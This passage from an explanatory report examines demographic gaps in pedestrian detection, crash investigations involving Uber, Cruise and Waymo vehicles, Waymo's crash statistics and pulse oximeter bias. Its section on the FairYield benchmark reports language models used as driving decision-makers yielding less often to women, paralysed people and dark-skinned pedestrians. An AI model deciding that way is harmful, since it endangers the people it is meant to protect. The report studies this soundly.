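where H is the person's real height, Z is the distance from the camera, and f is the focal length of the camera measured in pixels. With f = 1,000, an adult of 1.75 metres is 50 pixels tall at a distance of 35 metres. A child of 1.1 metres reaches that height only at 22 metres.

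If a detector needed 50 pixels to find someone, the difference in danger between an adult and a child would depend on the car's speed. With the reaction time and braking assumed in the earlier example of a child at a crossing, a car needs about 12 metres to stop from 40 km/h and about 25 metres from 60 km/h. It would stop in time for both at 40 km/h, but at 60 km/h it would stop only for the adult and would hit the child.

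The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Li and colleagues compared the sizes of the boxes that annotators drew around people and found that children and undetected people both tend to have small ones. They didn't compare children with adults whose boxes were the same size, which would have separated the effect of size from other causes. Children may also be rare in the detectors' training images, as they are in the test images. Adding more pictures of children would help if rarity is the cause, while a sharper camera or a lower speed would help if the cause is size.

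The measured gap may also be smaller than the real one. The annotators labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall and with little or nothing hiding them, so the children in the sample were probably closer to the camera on average than the adults.

The same geometry suggests a problem for wheelchair users. Someone whose head is 1.3 metres above the ground while seated would reach a height of 50 pixels in the image at 26 metres, barely beyond the stopping distance from 60 km/h. This is only a calculation, and a wheelchair also changes a person's outline, which could make detection easier or harder. Li and colleagues had no labels for disability, so they could not measure how often the eight detectors miss wheelchair users. They list disability among the attributes for which researchers still need labelled images.

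### Why the skin-tone figure changed

The first version of the study, in 2023, reported a second large gap, by skin colour. King's College London's *driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* put it at just over 7.5 percentage points in favour of light-skinned people, and said a major cause was that training images contain more light-skinned people. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children*, which covered the study before peer review, put skin colour before age in its headline.

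In the revised version, the detectors miss light-skinned people slightly more often, but the average gap of 0.44 points is not significant. The abstract of the journal version, *Bias behind the Wheel Fairness Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, emphasises age instead.

Both versions contain dry-weather results for each detector, and comparing them shows where the change came from. Each gap below is the miss rate for dark-skinned people minus the miss rate for light-skinned people.

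| Dry weather | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned people missed by YOLOX | 33.7% | 3.5% |
| Dark-skinned people missed by RetinaNet | 33.2% | 3.8% |
| Average gap, other six detectors | 1.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Average gap, all eight detectors | 7.4 points | 0.4 points |

Nearly all of the original gap came from YOLOX and RetinaNet. If the team had corrected the skin-tone labels, the results of all eight detectors should have changed, because they share those labels. The other six hardly changed, so the error was most likely in running or scoring those two. Both are one-stage detectors, which locate and classify people in a single pass. The first version concluded that this type discriminates against dark-skinned pedestrians, but the study no longer supports that conclusion.

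The revised average still combines two different patterns. All four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people more often than dark-skinned people, by 2.5 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant for three of them. Three of the four pedestrian detectors missed dark-skinned people more often, but none of those differences was significant. The pedestrian detectors missed 43% to 65% of people in each group on the American images, so their small gaps don't mean much. King's College London used uneven training data to explain a difference that mostly didn't exist, though such data may well cause gaps in other systems.

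### An earlier finding on skin tone

The idea that driving software overlooks dark-skinned people goes back to Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*. They used the same dataset, BDD100K, and sorted pedestrians into lighter and darker groups on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to predict how easily skin burns. Their counts of 2,724 lighter and 789 darker people match those of Li and colleagues exactly, so the two studies almost certainly share labels.

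Wilson and colleagues based their main result on a separate, smaller set of 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. They measured average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more people and raises fewer false alarms. Across eight models, average precision was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people when boxes had to reach an IoU of 0.75. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it was 92.0% and 91.4%. The models found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. An inaccurate box can matter because a car uses it to locate the person, but failing to detect the person is a much bigger problem.

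Even the gap in box accuracy is uncertain. Wilson and colleagues calculated that they would need about 12,000 lighter and 4,000 darker people to confirm a gap of 5 points. They also ran the eight models on the larger collection, which the models had not seen in training. At the strict standard, the scores were 62.0% for lighter people and 62.2% for darker people, and at the usual standard the models did better on darker people. After the team removed partly hidden people, a gap of 3.5 points reappeared at the strict standard but not at the usual one. In the appendix, the team suggests sampling error or some difference between the two collections as the explanation.

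Later papers have sometimes made the finding sound more specific than it was. Wilson and colleagues found that one detector's precision was 2.8 points lower on darker-skinned people across all the images, day and night. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite this as a 2.8% gap in low light. In the night images, that detector did better on darker-skinned people, though there were only 15 of them.

So neither study gives good reason to think that public detectors miss dark-skinned people more often at the usual standard. But both cover only people who appear large in the image. Annotators could not judge skin tone reliably in small images, so Wilson and colleagues kept only boxes of at least 10,000 pixels, for example 65 by 154. A gap could still exist for people farther away, particularly at dusk, when the image gives a detector the least information.

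Wilson and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap by training a detector with errors on darker-skinned people counting three times as much as before. Its average precision at the strict standard rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people. Both groups benefited, and the gap narrowed slightly, from 6.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

### Darkness and weather

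In Li and colleagues' tests, the average miss rate rose from 18.8% by day to 37.7% at night for adults, and from 41.3% to 63.2% for children. An adult at night was almost as likely to go undetected as a child in daylight.

The detectors also showed a gender gap at night, when they missed 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women. All eight did worse on women, six of them significantly. By day they missed 17.2% of men and 17.3% of women. Height alone can't explain the gap at night, because the height difference between men and women is the same by day. Lower contrast may be part of the reason, since the gender gap also widened in low-contrast images, and differences in clothing could contribute. Rain made little difference to any of the gaps.

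Li and colleagues take the daytime results as evidence against a trade-off between fairness and performance, because the detectors were both more accurate and fairer in good light. But this compares two lighting conditions rather than two detector designs, and developers can't choose daylight. Brightening the images in software, as Li and colleagues suggest, might bring some of the benefit.

Lighting and weather also complicate any comparison of groups. If one group appears more often in dark or crowded scenes, a detector may do worse on it for reasons unrelated to the people themselves. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) addressed this using both photographs and Carla, a driving simulator. In a simulator, researchers can place pedestrians who differ in skin tone or body size in the same street, then add fog or reduce the light. The study found that detection depends on the severity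 of the weather, the distance to the car and the mix of groups in the scene. Simulation isolates a cause better than photographs do, provided the detector responds to computer-generated people roughly as it does to real ones.

### Is a blind spot for a pose unfair?

Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied what pedestrians were doing rather than who they were. They used 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, nearly ten times as many as Li and colleagues had labelled by age. The dataset already recorded the position of 17 joints on each body, whether each joint was visible, and which way the person faced. The team used software to determine from these records whether each person's legs were together and whether an elbow was bent. They then tested eight detectors, some newer than those in the earlier study.

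With a confidence cut-off of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. They missed people with their legs together 6.8 percentage points more often than people with their legs apart or a knee bent. Miss rates for people with straight arms and people with bent arms differed by 4.9 points. The detectors missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people seen from the front and 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind.

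Hidden joints mattered more, especially those in the lower body. The miss rate rose by an average of 21.1 points when something hid an ankle, knee or hip, compared with 12.2 for the arms and shoulders and 4.7 for the head. A person standing behind a parked car with only the upper body showing is therefore particularly hard to detect.

With so many pedestrians, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant, so Khoshkdahan and colleagues also reported Cohen's h, which measures the size of a difference between two proportions and doesn't grow with the sample. The effects of pose were small, averaging between 0.07 and 0.16, while the effect of a hidden ankle or knee was about 0.55. They also repeated the tests on people more than 110 pixels tall, the kind of check that the comparison of children and adults lacked. Every gap stayed in the same direction, and the average pose gaps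 changed by less than 1.5 points, so the small size of distant figures can't account for the gaps.

The most accurate detector, a version of Cascade R-CNN trained on pedestrians, also had the smallest gaps. At the same cut-off, it missed 5.6% of people overall, and a hidden ankle added only about 6 percentage points to the miss rate. Much of the problem with pose and hidden joints therefore seems to be weak detection in general.

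Khoshkdahan and colleagues treat all of these differences as matters of fairness and measure them by the equal opportunity difference, but this uses the word "fairness" too broadly. Everyone stands with their legs together at some point, and almost everyone crosses a road side-on to the traffic. If all pedestrians spend similar amounts of time in each pose, they share the extra risk evenly over a year. Missing more pedestrians seen from the side is a safety problem because it affects people while they are crossing, but it doesn't by itself put one person in more danger than another.

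It becomes a fairness problem if some people adopt a difficult pose more than others. The resulting difference between groups a and b is

gap between groups = (s(a) − s(b)) × gap between poses

where s is the share of time that members of the group spend in the pose, provided that the groups are alike in other respects. Suppose frail older people, who tend to take short steps, have their legs together 80% of the time while crossing, and other adults 40%. The pose gap of 6.8 points would then make the detector miss the older people 2.7 points more often. Hidden joints could produce a bigger difference. Parked cars conceal more of a child's body than of an adult's, and parts of a wheelchair can cover the user's legs wherever they go.

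Tests by pose can therefore reveal a disadvantage for a group that nobody has labelled, if researchers know how its members stand and move.

### Software that decides whether to yield

Driving software can also detect a pedestrian correctly and then decide not to stop. Some researchers are testing general-purpose language models as decision-makers for cars, hoping that the models' broad knowledge will help in situations nobody programmed for. These models learn from human writing and images, and human drivers are biased. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites US research in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to let them cross.

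Yoldas and colleagues built a benchmark called FairYield to test the models. For models that work with text, they prepared 3,157 written descriptions of real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They removed any mention of who the pedestrian was, then added a characteristic such as "female", "elderly" or "wheelchair user" and asked whether the car should stop. Everything else stayed the same, so the added words must have caused any change in the answers.

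Qwen-3, a model small enough to run in a car, varied most. It chose to stop in 92% of scenes without information about gender, but in only 61% when the pedestrian was female and 10% when the pedestrian was described as paralysed. The other three models usually stopped almost every time, though they too stopped less often for paralysed pedestrians. Llama-3.1 stopped for them in 95% of scenes, compared with at least 99.6% for every other disability description. For GPT-4o, the largest model tested, most differences were not statistically significant, and some of the significant ones were as small as half a percentage point.

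The result for paralysed pedestrians calls for some caution, because a description of a paralysed person starting to walk across a road makes little sense, and a model might predict that the person will stay put. Wheelchair users are a more realistic case, and they were not among the three disability groups to whom Qwen-3 yielded least (paralysed people, people who do not speak and people with ADHD). The scoring may also exaggerate the effects. Yoldas and colleagues took whichever answer the model rated more probable, so a word that lowers the probability of "stop" from 52% to 48% reverses the answer. Neither point explains away the gender result, since being female has no bearing on whether a car should stop.

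The team could not change only the pedestrian in a photograph, so they tested models that work with images on 23,812 images that each contained a single pedestrian. They first asked each model whether the pedestrian meant to cross and whether the car had to stop for the pedestrian to cross safely. If the model answered yes to both, they asked it whether the car should stop and, separately, asked it to classify the pedestrian's gender, ethnicity and other characteristics.

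Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the people it classified as "fair white" and 0% of those it classified as "dark". Qwen-3-VL stopped for 35% of women and 28% of men, the reverse of the pattern in the text-only Qwen-3. This test is weaker than the text-only test because the groups depend on the models' own classifications and the scenes differ in more than the pedestrian.

More alarming, these models rarely stopped for anyone. In scenes where the same model had just judged that the car needed to stop, the median stopping rate across groups ranged from 1% for LLaVA-NeXT to 30% for Qwen-3-VL. Closing the gaps between groups would still leave such a model far too dangerous to drive. Most of the models were small, and GPT-4o was more than two years old when the study appeared in September 2026, so the exact rates are probably weak evidence about the best current models.

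The text results suggest that a developer who passes written descriptions from one model to another could filter out personal details as a precaution. Models tended to stop more often when the description contained no such details, but the model that wrote the descriptions mentioned gender 258 times without being asked to. Auditing can be harder, because GPT-4o would not answer questions about the gender or ethnicity of people in images and the team had to leave it out of the image test.

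According to Yoldas and colleagues, these decisions can lead to injury indirectly, because pedestrians who wait longer become impatient and take more risks. A decision not to stop for someone already in the road would be more directly dangerous, unless a separate emergency braking system took over.

### What single images leave out

Most of the detection results come from software that looks at one photograph at a time. A car's cameras take many pictures a second, and its software can track a person from one to the next. Suppose a detector misses children 43.89% of the time and adults 23.75%, the averages that Li and colleagues found. If misses in successive pictures were independent, the chance of missing someone in ten pictures running would be

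children: 0.4389¹⁰, or about 1 in 3,800

adults: 0.2375¹⁰, or about 1 in 1.75 million

If misses were independent across ten pictures, both risks would become far smaller, but the ratio between them would grow from less than 2 to more than 400. Independence is unrealistic, because a child who is too small to detect in one picture is nearly the same size a tenth of a second later, and still behind the same parked car. If software that missed someone in the first picture always missed them in the rest, ten pictures would be no better than one, and the ratio would stay below 2. The real ratio lies somewhere in between, and tests on single images can't measure it.

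Other sensors make the results even harder to apply to a commercial car. Many driverless cars, including Waymo's, combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Lidar supplies its own light, so it should reduce any gap that comes from darkness. It would probably help less with the gap between children and adults, since small bodies are harder for lidar to detect too. A car can also brake for a child without recognising the child as a person, as long as it detects something solid in the road.

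Companies also train their detectors on images from their own fleets. The nearest link between Li and colleagues' detectors and a deployed system is Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's driving platform, which uses detectors from the same YOLO family as YOLOX. A commercial detector trained on far more images of children could have a much smaller gap. But it could also have weaknesses that public tests miss, because they leave out many of the smallest and best-hidden pedestrians. A company could settle much of this by publishing the distance at which its complete system first reacts to children, adults and wheelchair users, by day and at night.

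## From a missed person to a crash: evidence from cars on the road

Without such figures, the evidence about complete vehicles comes from crash investigations, internal company papers, recalls and fleet statistics. This evidence helps test three premises of the bias argument, namely that nothing else in the system catches the error, that the error exposes someone to harm, and that average figures hide the problem. In a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, a test car detected a woman more than five seconds before hitting her but failed to predict where she was going, and every backup also failed. Later cases put children in danger, mostly because of how the cars then behaved rather than any proven weakness in detecting children. Waymo's robotaxis now injure so few pedestrians that the published totals could hide a serious danger only if it affected a fairly small group, but Waymo doesn't publish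 results for such groups.

### A woman the car detected but did not brake for

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a main road in Tempe. There was no crosswalk. An Uber operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious US transport accidents, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a second-by-second record of what the software made of her:

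| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
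| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

Whenever Uber's software changed an object's classification, it discarded the record of the object's earlier movement, so it repeatedly treated the woman as a new object that had never moved. If it kept classifying her as a vehicle or a bicycle, it predicted that she would travel along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It treated unknown objects as stationary.

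The software also gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict from someone's movement that they would cross elsewhere, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. The NTSB attributes this failure to the missing crosswalk and a design that did not allow for jaywalking. The bicycle may have contributed, since a person pushing one looks partly like a cyclist.

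The car had room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres away and travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h). It needed about 42 metres to stop, even within the limits Uber had set on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake. The car tracked a solid object for more than five seconds but kept going because it mispredicted the object's path.

Three backups could still have saved her. The first was the software's emergency braking. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it made the software wait one second before responding to an emergency. By then the car could no longer avoid the collision, and the designers had not let it brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown with 0.2 seconds left, then hit her at 39 mph.

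The Volvo also had factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

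The last backup was the operator, who was looking down towards her phone. She had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the woman or reduced the impact.

The Tempe crash therefore supports the premise that nothing else catches the error, but only for a car in which Uber had disabled one backup and delayed another. If Volvo's automatic braking had been on, the same mistake would probably not have killed anyone. The premise about harm needs no further proof here.

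The earlier record contained little warning of the crash. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. In the previous 18 months, they had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of these, and none involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. This fits the premise that dangerous errors are hidden in summary figures, though operators may have prevented other collisions by taking over.

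It is harder to judge whether the error was unfair. As with pose, that depends on whether some people cross outside crosswalks more often than others, perhaps because their streets have few crosswalks. The NTSB did not study this. The fault also lay in a design decision, so a shortage of training images may have played no part.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

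### Cruise's papers on children

In October 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. A month later The Intercept, a US news site, described internal safety papers from Cruise. According to Gizmodo's *Cruise knew its robotaxis struggled to detect children* (2023), the papers showed that the cars had trouble detecting children and did not drive more cautiously near them.

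In one test, the software recognised a child-sized dummy but the car still hit it at 28 mph (45 km/h), according to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*. A test of the detector alone would have counted this as a successful detection, because the failure came later, somewhere in prediction, planning or braking. Closing the gap in miss rates between children and adults would therefore not have prevented the collision.

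Newsio's *Cruise robotaxis in crisis* (2023) quotes a remark from the papers that the cars might need to tell children from adults to take more care around them. This is sensible because children are more likely to run into the road without looking, so a car that detects everyone equally well and treats everyone alike can still be more dangerous to children. Cruise tried to fix its cars' problem with identifying children, but they got worse at it, according to Futurism.

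The Intercept also reported that Cruise ran fewer driverless cars by day to avoid meeting children. This reduces the risk to children because they meet fewer robotaxis, but the rate of dangerous failures per encounter with a child stays the same. It also makes the average across all encounters look better. If children's share of encounters in the earlier example fell from 3% to 1%, the overall rate would drop from 1.27 to 1.09 dangerous failures per 100,000 encounters.

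Cruise denied that its cars were unsafe. Its communications director, Erik Moser, told The Intercept that driverless operations had always done better than a human benchmark and that no Cruise car had hit a child on the road. Moser put the risk at one potential collision with a child per 300 million miles and said that Cruise had since reduced it.

No one could have confirmed that rate from driving alone. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 300 million miles requires about 900 million miles without such a collision. That is roughly four times the distance Waymo's fleet had driven without a human driver by March 2026.

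Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor interviewed by The Intercept, took one memo to mean that Cruise's cars could hit more children than the average ride-hailing driver would. He thought it egregious that Cruise still claimed a better record than human drivers. But the memo and Moser's claim could both be true, because a fleet can have fewer crashes overall than human drivers and still hit more children. If The Intercept's account is accurate, Cruise is the clearest example of an average hiding a danger to one group from the public, although Cruise's own staff had written the danger down.

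The Cruise papers do not settle the premise about harm. No child is known to have been injured, but the official count of pedestrian incidents was incomplete. 404 Media's *Feds have no idea how many times Cruise driverless cars hit pedestrians* reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, described the total for Cruise as unknown.

### Robotaxis that drove past school buses

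US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or holding out its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), into Waymo robotaxis that broke this rule.

Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles that December. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains that the cars slowed or stopped for the bus but then set off again too early. Waymo had programmed them not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way and moved the car on.

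Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions. It finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. The company considered its fixes sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The cars continued to pass school buses. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. It sent a human assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

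This differs from the fault behind Waymo's recall. The car had correctly stopped, and the human check that should have caught errors introduced one. A backup that can overrule a correct decision can make matters worse. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars behave more safely around school buses than human drivers do. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus, which makes that claim easier to believe, although a single bus stop can't establish a rate.

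The NTSB later added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA found most of the incidents it had counted happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March".

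The fact that most of the counted incidents came after the fix shows that the behaviour did not stop, but not that the fix had no effect. The first known incident from the recalled fault came only eight weeks before Waymo finished the update, and nearly a year passed between the update and the query. If there had been 12 incidents in the two months before the fix and 18 in the twelve months after, most would have followed it even though the monthly rate had fallen by three quarters. The real numbers are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo's reply is also weaker than it sounds, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and issue a ticket, and schools close for part of the period since March.

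The danger falls mainly on children because they are the most likely to be crossing near a stopped school bus. One of the Austin incidents happened on a special-needs route, so disabled children may have been among those at risk. A planning error that occurs only around school buses will endanger children far more than adults, even if the cars detect both equally well.

These incidents were hazards in Leveson's sense. In one, a Waymo car set off while a student was crossing the road. It is unclear whether anything else would have prevented an injury. Waymo stresses in its recall report that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people kept working as the cars drove past. School officials recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and no collisions are known. By the rule of three, 25 passes without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 12% per pass.

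The incidents do support the premise about averages. Because no one was hurt, they add nothing to Waymo's injury statistics, however many there were.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a 9-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 8:30 in the morning, the child got out of a car in a queue and hurried across the road between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo car was approaching at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked but struck the child, who reported minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

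Waymo said the child "suddenly entered the roadway", according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. The company said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also claimed, based on its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

That comparison assumes the human driver starts at the same speed as the car. NHTSA is investigating more broadly, in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), whether the car was appropriately cautious given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The car was within the 25 mph limit, about 12 metres beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, but a careful driver might have gone more slowly.

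Speed matters at such short distances. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a car travelling at 17 mph needs about 6.4 metres to stop, and one at 10 mph needs about 2.8. If a child appeared 5 metres ahead, the faster car would hit the child at about 10 mph and the slower one would stop in time. Waymo could therefore be right about the braking even if NHTSA concludes that the car was going too fast.

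The collision supports the premise about harm. Braking served as a backup that reduced the injury but did not prevent it. The collision does not establish whether the system made an error. Nothing published suggests that the car would have reacted sooner to an adult, although parked vehicles tend to hide children more completely. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and School Bus Fleet estimated that the final report was one to two years away.

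### What Waymo's crash totals can and cannot hide

Waymo compares its crash record with that of human drivers and updates the comparison every few months. By March 2026 its cars had travelled 220.6 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company estimates how many injury crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, then counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the counts and assume that the human estimate is exact. The last column comes from the 24 September update (Waymo, 2026).

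| Injury crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval | Reduction after 270 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 81 | 6 | 93% | 84–97% | 93% |
| Cyclists | 56 | 9 | 84% | 69–93% | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 38 | 6 | 84% | 66–94% | 82% |

The September figures amount to 87 fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 56 fewer that injured cyclists and 36 fewer that injured motorcyclists, according to Waymo's current data page. These figures imply that Waymo's own crash counts were still in single digits, so the intervals for the newer results would be about as wide as those for the earlier ones.

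The estimate for human drivers is uncertain too. Waymo raises it to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without this correction, the estimate would be about 55 pedestrian injury crashes instead of 81, and the reduction would still be 89%. Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day, which affects crash rates.

Safety advocates have objected that robotaxis sometimes travel empty, so fewer people are on board to be injured. Waymo replied, in an article in The Verge Today, that this is unlikely to explain the whole reduction. Empty trips hardly affect the pedestrian figure, because an empty car can still injure a pedestrian.

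An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile overall than human drivers, close to the 82% in Waymo's own data to March.

The two sources differ more by city. Compared with human drivers, IIHS found 76% fewer crashes of all reportable kinds in Phoenix, only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and a slightly higher rate in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's injury comparison shows its largest reduction, 90%, in San Francisco. Differences in what each source counts and Waymo's adjustment for the streets its cars use may explain part of this. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), IIHS also complained that the patchy US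 data collection system makes accurate comparisons difficult.

Waymo divides its results by city and type of crash. Its downloadable files, described in its release notes (Waymo, 2025), also give miles by location. Waymo does not give any of these figures separately for children, disabled people or people with different skin tones, so readers cannot tell from them whether its cars endanger any of these groups more than others.

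The total still limits how badly any one group can have fared. Waymo's cars had 6 pedestrian injury crashes where human drivers would have had 81, or about 7% as many. Even if all six had injured members of one group, that group would have done worse than with human drivers only if it made up less than 7% of the pedestrians whom human drivers injure. The total in the earlier example could hide a large danger to children because it was so close to its target, but a total far below the human rate can hide much less harm.

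Suppose children make up 10% of the pedestrians whom human drivers injure. Then about 8 of the 81 expected crashes would have involved a child. The Santa Monica collision is probably one of Waymo's six crashes. If it was the only one involving a child, Waymo's cars injured 88% fewer children than human drivers would have. If all six involved children, the reduction was only 26%, which could easily be due to chance with so few crashes.

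The total gives almost no information about smaller groups. If wheelchair users make up 1% of injured pedestrians, we would expect human drivers to have injured 0.8 of them over Waymo's mileage. A fleet that posed the same risk to them as human drivers do would have a 44% chance of injuring none, and a fleet that posed twice the risk would have a 20% chance. Even if Waymo published a count of zero, that would rule out only injury rates more than about 3.7 times the human rate.

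A comparison for children looks feasible, because US police reports usually record an injured person's age and Waymo would have only a few of its own cases to check. Comparisons by disability or skin tone are harder, because crash records rarely include either in a usable form. Tests of complete cars, with dummies or in simulation, would produce evidence on both long before crash statistics could.

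## Medical devices that misread some patients

A hospital can measure a device's error on each patient, whereas crash records seldom show which group an injured person belonged to. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates how much oxygen the blood carries, and a laboratory test on blood from an artery gives the true figure. Several large studies comparing the two found that oximeters read higher on dark skin than on light skin, so they miss more cases of dangerously low oxygen in dark-skinned patients. Other studies found no important difference, partly because some included hardly any dark-skinned patients.

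An oximeter by itself displays a blood-oxygen reading for a nurse or patient to act on. Some ventilators now use that reading to adjust the oxygen they deliver automatically, which makes the oximeter the sensor of a critical autonomous system. If the oximeter reads too high, a precise controller will keep the patient's blood oxygen too low. This follows from how such controllers work, but the main trial in ventilated children could not have detected this error.

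### How an oximeter works, and why pigment matters

Haemoglobin is the protein in blood that carries oxygen, and oxygen saturation is the percentage of it that is carrying oxygen. Haemoglobin absorbs much more red light when it carries no oxygen, but its absorption of infrared light changes far less. An oximeter shines both kinds of light into the finger. Each heartbeat pushes in fresh arterial blood, so the light reaching the detector dips slightly.

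Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, describe the calculation. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal (AC) by the steady part (DC), and then it compares the colours:

R = (AC_red / DC_red) / (AC_infrared / DC_infrared)

It converts R into a saturation using a curve that the manufacturer has fitted to experimental measurements. A common textbook approximation is

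saturation = 110 − 25 × R

so an R of 0.64 gives a reading of 94%.

Skin pigment does not completely cancel out of this calculation. Melanin does not pulse, so if it blocked half of the red light at every wavelength, AC and DC would both fall by half and R would stay the same. Pologe, You and colleagues (2025), in *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, attribute the remaining effect to the red light-emitting diode (LED), which produces a band of wavelengths rather than a single one. Melanin absorbs more of the shorter wavelengths, so the light that gets through has a longer average wavelength. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs that light less strongly, so R falls and the reading rises.

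For example, blood with 88% oxygen saturation should give an R of 0.88. If pigment lowers R to 0.76, the oximeter shows 91%. The error is small when nearly all the haemoglobin carries oxygen but grows as oxygen falls, when doctors most need an accurate reading.

Pologe and colleagues tested this explanation with nail polish that absorbs red light much as melanin does. The polish made a conventional oximeter read too high on an artificial finger but did not affect a prototype that used lasers, which emit almost a single wavelength. They then tested nine volunteers with dark skin and nine with light skin. The variance of the errors was about 5.5 for each of two conventional oximeters and 3.5 for the laser version. The study was small, and some of its authors work for the company that developed the prototype. But *Ninety years of pulse oximetry*, a review of the technology, also describes a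 simulation in which the light source's bandwidth affected the size of the bias.

Putcha and colleagues used pigs with naturally spotted skin to compare pigmented and unpigmented patches on the same animal. The red signal from pigmented patches responded less to changes in oxygen. This is strong evidence that pigment itself causes an error, because the two patches share the same blood, whereas groups of hospital patients can differ in many other ways. It is less clear how much of the error comes from the shift in wavelength and how much from melanin absorbing and scattering red light before it reaches the blood.

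The bias argument begins with groups that are rare in the data or hard for sensors to measure, and dark-skinned patients can be both. Including more of them in the tests used to fit the calibration curve would help only partly, because a single curve fitted to everyone would still give readings that are too high for some skin tones and too low for others.

### How often oximeters miss low oxygen

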